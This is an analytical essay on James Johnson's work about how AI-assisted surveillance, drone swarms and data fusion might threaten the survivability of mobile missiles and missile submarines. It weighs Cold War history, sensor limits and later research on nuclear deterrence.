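# James Johnson on AI, counterforce and the survivability of nuclear second-strike forces

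## Why nuclear retaliation depends on hiding, and where Johnson takes up the question

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) could help a state find the mobile missiles and submarines that its rival depends on for nuclear retaliation. In Johnson's view, this possibility can weaken confidence in deterrence whether or not the technology works. He is contributing to a debate that began in the 1950s over whether a nuclear-armed state can be sure that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack.

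### Retaliation, hardening and concealment

Nuclear deterrence relies on a government holding back from attacking because it expects the victim to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It has reason to expect this only if the victim would still have weapons to fire. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. Survivability is the likelihood that enough forces would outlast the attack to retaliate. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green write in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the usual standard for "enough" is "unacceptable damage," but that analysts disagree about what this means.

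Many theorists believe that secure second-strike forces changed international politics. If neither side can escape destruction, winning a missile exchange gains little, and a crisis becomes a contest of nerve. Most deterrence theorists think such contests favour the side defending the existing order, which makes war less likely.

Counterforce strategy means attacking an enemy's military forces, here its nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Its most ambitious form is a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy so much of an arsenal that the victim cannot retaliate effectively. The attacker need not destroy every weapon if it believes it can disable the rest or bear the damage from retaliation.

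In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), Johnson defines strategic stability as the absence of any incentive for a country to launch a nuclear first strike, but acknowledges that scholars have never agreed on a definition. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), Johnson divides strategic stability into three kinds. First-strike stability exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation from surviving forces. Crisis stability exists when a crisis does not itself push either side to attack first. Arms-race stability exists in peacetime when neither side's forces have a gap that the other could exploit. Survivable weapons matter most directly to first-strike stability, but a state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack will also behave differently in a crisis and will probably build more weapons.

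A state can protect its arsenal by hardening it or by hiding it. Hardening usually means putting missiles in reinforced underground silos. An attacker knows where a silo is, but a warhead has to land close by to destroy it. Silos offer less protection as missiles become more accurate, and Long and Green cite the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern accuracy makes attacks on even the hardest silos extremely effective. Numbers and speed also help protect an arsenal, and during the 1960s the Soviet Union added silos, put several warheads on some missiles and cut its response time from hours to minutes.

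Concealment leaves an attacker with no location to aim at. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, can leave the spot where a satellite photographed it. A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), which is nuclear-powered and carries long-range nuclear missiles, can stay hidden at sea for a whole patrol. These two became the main hidden forces once the United States had learned to find everything that stood still. By the end of the Cold War, many analysts treated having a good number of either as almost the same as having a secure second strike.

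### Concealment before AI

Long and Green think this confidence was seriously exaggerated. They begin with fixed targets because experts had once called those impossible to find too. In the 1950s most analysts at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much early nuclear strategy took shape, assumed Soviet secrecy would keep American planners from finding Soviet bomber bases. Meanwhile, in a project code-named Wringer, American interviewers debriefed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. The interviews yielded maps and technical drawings of military sites. Spy planes added photographs, and from the summer of 1960 the Corona satellites covered the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this intelligence, wrote that year that Soviet bombers,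 which took six to eight hours just to load, were "sitting ducks".

The first Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so boats from the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to bring American targets within reach. The US Navy listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System, a network of underwater microphones. The network used a layer of the ocean where changes in temperature and pressure bend sound waves back and forth, so noise travels hundreds of miles with little loss. It gave only a rough location for a submarine, which aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched. An attack submarine might then follow a Soviet boat for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

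The Soviet navy adapted with its Delta-class submarines, which entered service in the 1970s and carried missiles with enough range to hit the United States from waters near home. Soviet warships could protect them there, and the shallow sea interfered with long-distance listening. The Americans responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays, sensors they could lay at short notice, and attack submarines that picked up Soviet submarines as they left port. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Intelligence centres combined readings from many sensors and sources into one estimate of what was where, a practice the military calls data fusion, and issued a daily report on Soviet submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that the navy could have done "something quite serious to the Soviet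 SSBN force on very short notice".

The search for mobile missiles started late. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a road vehicle. That July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack "relocatable targets". According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

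Long and Green reconstruct how the search could have worked. An SS-25 travelled with a command post, a support vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their crews had reason to talk by radio. Satellites could place a transmitter only within an area several kilometres across, which was too coarse for targeting. Analysts could locate a missile more precisely by reading the messages, if a crew reported its arrival at a coded location that they had already matched to a place on the map. The launcher also weighed more than 100 tons, which ruled out many roads. A strike would then have had to cover the remaining area with nuclear warheads before the launcher drove away, so the Air Force studied how to re-aim its own missiles faster. By 1988 it had a plan to re-aim ten missiles in just under 12 minutes. A stealthy drone that would have watched the launchers continuously never entered service, because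 the Cold War ended and its funding stopped.

The evidence for this history is stronger for submarines than for mobile missiles. The submarine evidence includes collisions, known listening systems and the word of a senior commander, Jeremiah, though he was describing his own service's success. The evidence on mobile missiles is mostly indirect: a well-funded task force, secondary accounts of broken Soviet codes, and two fully redacted pages on the subject in the NSA history. Long and Green call it "suggestive", which seems right.

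Sceptics cite the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green consider it a poor guide. Nobody had mapped the Iraqi launch sites beforehand, and Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, so there was little to intercept. The pilots dropped conventional bombs, which require a far more exact location than a nuclear warhead does, and their commanders accepted little risk to destroy a weapon that could not reach the United States. The Scud also weighed less than half as much as an SS-25. The point about radio silence supports their case less well than the others, since a nuclear-armed state could copy the Iraqi method. Long and Green answer that such a state would then have slow and uncertain control over its own weapons, or would have to let junior commanders decide when to fire.

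American tools improved after 1991. The US military acquired a stealth drone, the RQ-170, and ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks. For the war in Iraq, American engineers built a system that combined intercepts from ground, air and space in real time to locate a person using a telephone. Long and Green expect the same methods to work against missile crews.

They note that finding the weapons is only one of several things an attacker must get right, and they take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any date. Nearly all of their evidence concerns one very rich country that spent decades on the task. They think finding weapons matters more today against arsenals smaller than the Soviet one, and they suggest that a rival who watches such a search may come to fear a first strike even if retaliation still looks fairly certain. Johnson builds much of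 his case on that last suggestion.

### Johnson's route to the question

Johnson came to nuclear strategy through his work on US-China relations. He spent 20 years in finance before moving into academia, according to *OE in high places*, a profile by his old school, QE Barnet. He holds a doctorate in politics and international relations from the University of Leicester, speaks Mandarin, and in 2018 published a book on the US-China military relationship under President Obama. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, followed by an assistant professorship at Dublin City University. The University of Aberdeen lists him as Senior Lecturer and Director of Strategic Studies, and as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Belfer Center. His background shows in his usual example of a worried nuclear power, China, whose submarine force is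 young and small compared with the American one.

Johnson made the argument in stages. *Artificial intelligence and future warfare* (2019), in *Defense & Security Analysis*, makes the general claim that the rapid spread of AI could become a major source of instability and rivalry between great powers. Three articles followed in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, brings in the hidden forces. Johnson describes how drone swarms, groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate on a shared task, might hunt launchers and submarines, and reports that experts dispute whether this is feasible. His article in *The Washington Quarterly* explains what makes military AI dangerous in itself, chiefly its speed, biases and exposure to cyberattack, and why these dangers grow when there are several nuclear powers instead of two.

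The third, again in *Defense & Security Analysis*, connects the question to deterrence theory. In a section headed "Hunting for nuclear weapons in the digital age", Johnson asks directly how AI-assisted intelligence would affect the survivability of nuclear forces. He used the same heading for chapter 5 of *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021). That book is about the United States and China, and has separate chapters on drone swarms and hypersonic weapons, on cyber security, and on delegating strategic decisions to machines.

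In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Johnson concedes that AI might also strengthen a state's second-strike capability, for instance by making launch platforms harder to jam. His next book, *AI and the Bomb* (2023), has a wider subject. According to Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Johnson treats better surveillance for targeting as one of several ways AI could alter the nuclear balance, and focuses on inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something it did not expect the other to see as escalatory.

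Since then Johnson has turned to how people and machines make decisions in a crisis. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, uses two fictional wars over Taiwan to show how systems that are fast and opaque could drive escalation, and does not return to the search for hidden forces. His 2026 publications include articles on generative AI in nuclear crises and on human-machine decision-making, and a forthcoming book, *Machines at the Brink*, is about software that advises leaders. His argument about missiles and submarines therefore dates from 2019 to 2023, with most of the detail in 2020. AI has changed a great deal since, so a fair test of the argument has to use newer evidence than Johnson had.

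### AI as a multiplier

Johnson starts from the premise that AI, in isolation, is unlikely to be a strategic game changer. He calls it a "potentially powerful force multiplier" for developments that were already under way, including remote sensing, acoustic sensors, faster data processing and cyber weapons, and he thinks these would probably have come without it. For counterforce in particular, he expects AI to reinforce the destabilising effects of weapons that militaries already have. The 2022 essay repeats the premise almost unchanged.

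Johnson separates the weapons that AI might enhance, such as drones, precision missiles and hypersonic weapons (fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight), from the functions it might enable. The main function is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary, and another is automatic target recognition. He argues that together they could make the hunt for mobile arsenals faster, cheaper and more effective.

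This fits the Cold War record well. The Americans who followed Soviet submarines relied on microphones, intercepted messages and analysts who pieced the fragments together, and AI could do much of the analysts' work. But the premise also implies that better analysis cannot help if no sensor has picked up any trace of a submarine. How much AI adds will depend on what the sensors can detect, which differs greatly between missiles on roads and submarines at sea.

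In the deterrence article, Johnson also makes a stronger claim, that AI combined with the analysis of very large data sets can "dramatically improve" how well armed forces find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. AI could have so large an effect as a multiplier only if the sensors and weapons it enhances are already close to good enough, which has to be shown separately for launchers and for submarines. Johnson also cautions in the article that the whole discussion is "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavour", since nobody has yet seen AI at work in a real nuclear crisis.

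## How AI could help find and strike mobile missiles

Missiles on land are the easier target because a launcher is a large vehicle that cameras and radar can pick up in the open. To destroy one, an attacker must complete several steps. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect signs of launchers. Software or analysts recognise a launcher in the images and combine the sighting with other evidence, such as an intercepted radio message. The attacker then estimates where the launcher is heading and has to hit it before it gets away. American planners faced the same steps in the 1980s when they studied attacks on the SS-25, and Johnson thinks AI could help with each of them.

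### Swarms and hypersonic missiles

In his 2020 article for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Johnson writes that future AI will be increasingly able to make predictions from many scattered sets of data, and then to "locate, track, and target" strategic missiles, including those on mobile launchers. Most of what he says about launchers depends on this forecast. His only source is an April 2018 news article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, and he gives no measurement of how well any system combines such data or predicts where a launcher will go.

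Better evidence of official interest existed at the time. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) cites a June 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. Rafael Loss, who then worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also notes that US policy in 2018 called for the ability to find and target regional adversaries' mobile missiles. Neither the report nor the policy shows whether the Pentagon could do this.

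Johnson argues that swarms of drones with sensors and target-recognition software could spread out to look for missile launchers and the command posts that direct them, while dodging air defences. Swarms could also attack those defences with jammers, cyberweapons or missiles to clear a path for a disarming strike. Johnson suggests that hundreds of drones together might overwhelm even the defences of China's coastal regions.

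Johnson is more cautious in his endnotes than in his main text. The drones that armed forces were considering for swarms were small and had short ranges, while many states keep their nuclear facilities well inland, so another aircraft would have to carry the swarm most of the way. Johnson thought drones were unlikely to become a credible threat to nuclear forces within about five years, though he also reported a forecast that battery power and endurance would rise tenfold within a decade. Those five years have passed, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz still describes constant surveillance of launchers as something drones could potentially provide. He does not report that any country has achieved it.

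Johnson proposes hypersonic missiles for the last step, hitting a launcher that may drive off before the weapon lands. He describes software that would draw up a missile's flight plan within minutes, for a person to approve, and then correct the missile's course if the target moved. The missile's speed would give the launcher less time to escape, but a sensor would still have to keep tracking the launcher, and its new position would have to reach the missile in flight. Johnson also notes that these missiles can turn tightly only near the ground and close to the target, and that the intelligence and command systems they need have lagged behind the missiles.

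### How much the sensors can see

Johnson draws on Lieber and Press for the underlying trend in technology. Their *International Security* policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, summarises their 2017 article on the "new era of counterforce". They calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017, by which time a plausible strike could eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos. Over the same period, sensors became more varied, provided longer coverage and sent their data to commanders faster. Lieber and Press conclude that hiding is harder than ever, although they concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

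The silo figures do not apply to mobile launchers. A launcher has little protection against a nuclear blast, so accuracy was never the attacker's main difficulty. Greater accuracy did give states a reason to move missiles from silos to roads, which makes the argument about sensors more important.

Lieber and Press test that case on North Korea, and Loss reports their results. Twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four watching from outside the country and four flying over it, could keep about 97 per cent of the roads in view continuously. Both the satellites and the drones would use synthetic aperture radar, which produces images at night and through cloud. The drones would also use radar that detects moving objects.

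Johnson cites Lieber and Press on the general trend to support his premise that AI multiplies developments already under way, but he does not use their North Korean example. That example is of limited use to his argument because North Korea is small and has an antiquated air force, while China and Russia have far more road to watch and are much better able to shoot down a drone.

Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear engineer, examined what satellites could do without drones in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He designed several groups of radar satellites, simulated how often each would detect launchers, and modelled how an attacker would spread its warheads over the area where a launcher might be. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. In an earlier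 letter challenging Lieber and Press, MacDonald and the physicist Rachel Carr agreed that many technologies were improving but wanted much stronger evidence that a new era had begun.

However, space hardware is getting cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the Space Shuttle cost about $65,000 per kilogram to reach low orbit. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket costs about $1,500 per kilogram, and its Starship might bring that down to $500. The company Planet has 21 SkySat imaging satellites that can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and it plans to raise that rate to as many as 30 times a day.

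### Why a glimpse is not enough

The number of passes matters because launchers move. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction. Five minutes after a satellite loses sight of it, the launcher could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 30 minutes it could be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,827 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay.

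By this calculation, even 50 passes a day are too few. Evenly spaced passes would leave gaps of about 29 minutes, by the end of which the launcher could be almost anywhere in the larger circle. Thirty passes would leave gaps of 48 minutes, and six would leave gaps of four hours. Only continuous surveillance, such as the drones over North Korea would provide, avoids the problem.

Mobile missile launchers have to keep to routes that can bear their weight, so predicting their movements would be very useful to an attacker. Software that had learned how a missile unit usually moves might narrow the search from the whole area a launcher could have reached to a few stretches of road. A crew that knew this could choose its routes at random, or stop under cover and wait.

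The weapon's flight adds to the delay. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. In that time the imaginary launcher could drive 10 km, so it could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres, even if the attacker knew its exact position when the submarine fired.

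Horowitz accepts that AI could combine intelligence from many sources quickly enough to track launchers in near real time, but he doubts that a strike would work. The attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, and by then the launchers would have moved. Horowitz calls these obstacles unrelated to AI, which goes a little too far, since better prediction and faster re-aiming would both shrink the area the attacker has to hit. But his main point holds, because the weapons would still take time to arrive.

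### Telling launchers from trucks

Lieber and Press assume that an attacker will recognize a launcher once a sensor has detected it. Loss objects that this skips one of the hardest steps. He developed the point on the website War on the Rocks with the computer scientist Joseph Johnson (not James Johnson).

Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, point out that recognition software has many pictures of commercial trucks to learn from but few of missile launchers. Software trained on such an unbalanced collection can get a high score by hardly ever reporting a launcher, so it misses real ones. If engineers add artificial pictures of launchers to balance the collection, the software starts to mistake trucks for launchers. Sharper images may not help much, because a vehicle's shape does not always reveal its purpose and the extra detail gives the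 software more irrelevant features to learn.

The two also expect the other side to interfere, perhaps by hiding its launchers, changing how they look or slipping false examples into the attacker's training data. Since a disarming strike happens only once, the attacker could never check beforehand how well its software would work in a real one.

Even very good software would raise many false alarms, because launchers are rare. Suppose sensors pick up a million objects, 100 of which are launchers, and the software detects 99 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. It would find 99 launchers but also flag about 1,000 other objects, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

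Human observers made similar mistakes in the Scud hunt of 1991. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. The official air power survey, which Loss quotes, concluded that most and perhaps all of these targets were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors.

Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone swarms, replied to Loss and Joseph Johnson three weeks later on the same website in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He accepts that the technical problems are real but points out that no armed force would rely on AI alone. Analysts could check a suspected launcher against other images or send a drone for a closer look. They could also use what they know of the enemy's habits to narrow the search, and a swarm could carry several kinds of sensor to reduce false alarms.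 He thinks the attacker needs only a brief "window of opportunity" in which it knows enough to strike. He concedes that checking takes time and that AI is unlikely to threaten hidden forces from day to day.

Suppose, in the same illustration, that a second system with the same error rates examines the roughly 1,100 objects the first one flagged. If the two systems make their mistakes independently, the second will confirm 98 of the 99 launchers and only about one of the 1,000 other objects. This drop in false alarms is the best argument for data fusion. The second look will remove far fewer errors, however, if the enemy uses decoys that look like launchers to both systems.

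Kallenborn has the stronger argument on recognition, since Loss and Johnson mostly judge software that works alone. The two sides are close on deception. Kallenborn advises the United States to build more decoys and feed false data to enemy software, and a country that feared an American strike could do the same.

### Which limits better AI has eased

Some of the 2019 objection is now out of date. Loss and Johnson wrote that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples or easily carry knowledge from one area to another. General-purpose models now do both routinely, so a shortage of launcher pictures is less of an obstacle. Outsiders can't easily judge how much less because, as Kallenborn points out, governments probably keep the relevant data highly classified.

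Another of their arguments was weak even when they made it. They argued that AI scales poorly to larger problems, using the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where 60 cities already allow more routes than there are atoms in the known universe. The number of routes is an obstacle only for a program that tries them all, which practical programs do not. Recognising vehicles is also a different kind of task, in which processing twice as many images takes roughly twice as long.

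Their point about testing has held up better. An attacker can practise the search every day in peacetime and compare the results with other intelligence, so only the strike itself can't be rehearsed. But searching in peacetime may be poor practice for a crisis. Loss thinks North Korea probably keeps its nuclear weapons in underground stores and would send its launchers out in a crisis. Software trained on peacetime behaviour would then have to deal with behaviour that was rare or absent in its training data.

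AI might also help close gaps in sensor coverage, though less directly, by making satellites cheaper to design and build. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to expose its rival's launchers. A tenfold cut would lower MacDonald's cost estimate from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which a superpower could easily afford.

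Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is desk work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for making and launching rockets, so if AI did all the research and office work for nothing, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects savings in production too, partly because many components are expensive due to engineering and testing rather than materials. Those savings would have to be very large for total costs to fall tenfold.

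The countermeasures would also remain available if satellites became cheaper. MacDonald found that several methods of defeating radar satellites were cheap or already available, so he thought the satellites unlikely to endanger mobile missiles. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin had reached a similar view of China's DF-31 missile in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), doubting that a proposed American radar system could follow the launchers persistently if China took fairly simple precautions. Li still did not think the launchers were safe, because the American arsenal was so large that they might not survive a nuclear attack. Pimpale argues that a country behind in AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly, but gives only one sentence to how the satellites would find launchers and does not discuss decoys.

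The United States now has to think about hiding launchers as well as finding them. Its army and marines have formed new units in the Pacific with mobile missile launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the launchers' survival against Chinese forces as an open question and argues that countering Chinese surveillance may prove crucial. These units do not carry nuclear weapons, so losing some launchers would not take away the United States' ability to retaliate, but their crews have to hide from the same kinds of sensor. Fetter and Sankaran expect new technology to help the hiding side too, by giving it new ways to deceive an adversary and better warning of an attack.

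## How AI could help find submarines, and what stands in the way

Submarines are harder to find than launchers on land because most of the sensors that work on land don't work well through water. Light and radar reach only a short way into the sea, so a satellite can photograph a missile submarine in port but not after it dives. Sound travels much further, so navies have searched mainly by listening. AI might help them pick a submarine's sound out of the noise, combine readings from sensors that are far apart, and steer the uncrewed vessels that carry the sensors. Johnson's argument relies mostly on the uncrewed vessels.

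### A large, quiet object in a noisy sea

A ballistic missile submarine is about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, yet it is hard to hear. According to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, most of its noise comes from its propeller and the machinery that turns the reactor's heat into motion. Builders isolate the machinery from the outer hull so that less sound escapes. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009.

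Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Active sonar can therefore find a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo. A moving submarine also leaves a wake and slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, though the distortion is too weak to detect except from nearby. Radar satellites can sometimes detect traces of a submarine on the sea surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably find one that is deep and slow.

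Like software that looks for launchers, software that listens for submarines has to balance missed targets against false alarms. A search of a large area can involve millions of decisions an hour. At a million an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 240 false alarms a day, and a ship or aircraft might have to investigate each one. Operators therefore turn the sensitivity down and miss the faintest signals.

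AI could improve this trade-off. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The US Navy has nonetheless tested AI-powered sonar during the Rim of the Pacific exercise, Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. A British minister said in UK Defence Journal's *UK developing AI enabled sonar systems to monitor Atlantic* that Britain, Australia and the United States are working on a shared algorithm for submarine-hunting aircraft.

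Stefanick doubts that better processing will make up for quieter submarines. Software can gather a faint signal over a longer time or from a longer row of microphones, but the sea keeps changing how sound travels, which limits how much either method can help. The sea may also be getting harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine in most of the areas it studied.

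### Johnson's swarms at sea

Johnson's main example in 2020 was Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface ship developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The US Navy was then testing it for submarine searches, and it had sailed autonomously to Hawaii and back. Some observers thought such vessels might make the sea "transparent", so that submarines could no longer rely on hiding. Johnson notes that others strongly disputed this.

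Sea Hunter is an imperfect example of a threat to missile submarines because the DARPA programme that produced it was meant to track quiet diesel-electric submarines, as Johnson says in an endnote. Those submarines regularly have to take in air near the surface to recharge their batteries, while a nuclear-powered submarine can stay deep for its whole patrol.

Johnson also imagined swarms of underwater drones, surface vessels and aircraft that would share what they detected, overwhelm an enemy's defences, and find and destroy its submarines. They could carry sonar, magnetic detectors, heat sensors and lasers that look for wakes. Johnson thought the sensors and control software were available or well advanced, but that the drones still lacked enough battery life and processing power, and a good way to communicate under water.

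Johnson's most practical suggestion is to search at chokepoints, the narrow waters that submarines pass through after leaving port. Drones waiting there would have far less sea to search. He thinks they might eventually replace the crewed attack submarines that now do this work. American submarines did the same outside Soviet ports during the Cold War. Stefanick regards American attack submarines as the greatest threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines, but their number fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, which gives the United States a reason to want help from drones.

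### How much ocean a search has to cover

Johnson reports three objections to the idea that drone swarms could expose missile submarines. The drones' sensors probably could not detect deep submarines reliably. Batteries would limit the drones' range, and long missions would need much better batteries or fuel cells, and perhaps a way of storing energy that nobody has yet imagined. The submarines also patrol such vast areas that even many swarms would have a negligible chance of finding one. Johnson cites Jonathan Gates's 2016 article in *The RUSI Journal* on the energy needs of long missions and the size of the patrol areas.

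Johnson answers the objection about patrol areas by citing John Gower, a British rear admiral. Gower argued that a fairly even spread of sensors might be enough for "a viable search and detection plan" in the open ocean, so a swarm would not have to cover all of it.

A simple calculation supports Gower up to a point. Suppose a navy places sensors 200 km apart in a grid, and each can detect a submarine within 10 km. The sensors would cover less than 1 per cent of the sea at any moment, but a submarine moving at 9 km/h (about five knots) would still pass within range of one every nine days on average. A grid spanning 20 million square kilometres would need 500 sensors. If each sensor could detect a submarine only within 1 km, the average wait would grow to about three months, and the navy would need 5,000 sensors to bring it back to nine days. Gower's plan therefore depends on detecting quiet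 submarines from a useful distance, which the sceptics doubt sensors can do.

The size of the patrol area protects some countries more than others. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to Stefanick, and usually patrol without an escort. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in places such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, partly because American submarines could detect them on the way out. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, so the same grid would need only about 90 sensors there, which makes Gates's objection much weaker. But Russia and China can defend these nearby waters, known as bastions, with ships, aircraft, mines and their own attack submarines, and could remove or jam an intruder's sensors.

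### Detecting one submarine, trailing it and threatening a fleet

Johnson cites Gower to argue that swarms could "detect and track" submarines without covering the whole ocean, but the words he quotes mention only search and detection. A detection gives only a rough position at one moment, and submarines, like mobile launchers, keep moving.

A rough position may still leave a lot of sea to search. At its best, the American listening network of the Cold War could place a submarine within a radius of about 97 km, according to Finabel (2026), a European centre for military cooperation. A circle of that size covers nearly 30,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium.

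Searchers have more time than they would with a mobile launcher, because a submarine moves more slowly. After an hour, a submarine moving at 9 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 254 square kilometres, while a launcher driving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within about 11,300. Detecting the submarine again is the harder part. It may move into water that the searchers have already checked, so Stefanick estimates that a random search takes about three times as long as a full sweep for a stationary target. In the standard formula, the chance of finding the submarine by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time needed for one full sweep. The chance is 63 per cent after one sweep time and 95 per cent after three, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

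Trailing a submarine continuously would avoid having to search for it repeatedly. Johnson concedes that this "seems implausible" for drones working alone, because those with enough range are too slow. A grid of drones could hand over tracking from one to the next, but he expects that to be cumbersome over long distances.

Newer drones are faster, at least on paper. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists the American Orca's speed as 15 km/h and its range as 12,000 km. If it could sustain that speed, it would cover that range in about 33 days. China claims a speed of 37 km/h and a range of 18,500 km for a drone about 40 metres long. Either could keep pace with a submarine on a slow patrol, but a nuclear submarine that noticed an Orca behind it could easily outrun it.

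An attacker could also try to attach a tracking beacon to a submarine's hull. Stefanick thinks this very unlikely to work, since the owner guards its submarines in port and can send robots to inspect them. The owner could also detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to receive at a distance.

To threaten a whole fleet, the attacker would have to track every submarine at sea at the same time. If it could follow each of ten submarines 90 per cent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would know where all ten were only about 35 per cent of the time. It would then have to destroy them almost simultaneously, before any survivor received an order to fire. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol at a time, so it lacks the protection of having several at sea, and China's small fleet provides less of that protection than the American or Russian fleet would. A rival that learned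 to trail a single submarine reliably would be a serious problem for such countries.

In 2020 Johnson wrote that some experts did not expect a reliable and effective swarm of this kind for at least a decade, while others were more optimistic. He cited a 2016 paper by Sebastian Brixey-Williams. The articles by Gates and Gower are from the same year, so the debate Johnson describes is now ten years old.

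### What navies have built since

Britain's Atlantic Bastion programme resembles the spread of sensors Gower had in mind. It is meant to link ships, submarines, uncrewed craft and AI-powered acoustic sensors, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK launches Atlantic Bastion to counter Russia at sea*. At the launch in December 2025, the Royal Navy said government and industry had committed £14 million to testing and development that year. Twenty-six firms had proposed sensor technology, 20 companies were showing demonstrators, and the first equipment was due in the water in 2026.

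In April 2026 the Royal Navy reported that smaller companies had successfully demonstrated uncrewed technology. Five consortia were still competing to run the programme's first part, Atlantic Net, according to Janes, a defence publisher. The winner will own and operate the sensors and supply the navy with data. Algorithms will sort the data before it reaches naval analysts, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025). In a later phase, the navy will own uncrewed vessels itself.

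The programme shows that a government now takes AI-assisted ocean surveillance seriously enough to buy it, but it is weaker evidence of a threat to missile submarines. It aims to secure the North Atlantic against underwater threats in general, and a Russian missile submarine that stays in the Barents Sea has no need to enter the area. The £14 million was also a tiny sum for monitoring an ocean.

The United States has been slow to field large underwater drones. The Orca is about five years late, according to a government audit cited in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek report. DARPA's Manta Ray is expected to need another decade. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that the country has no major operational programme for such drones, though this could change quickly. He said that just crossing the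 Atlantic or Pacific uses a lot of a drone's space, energy and computing power.

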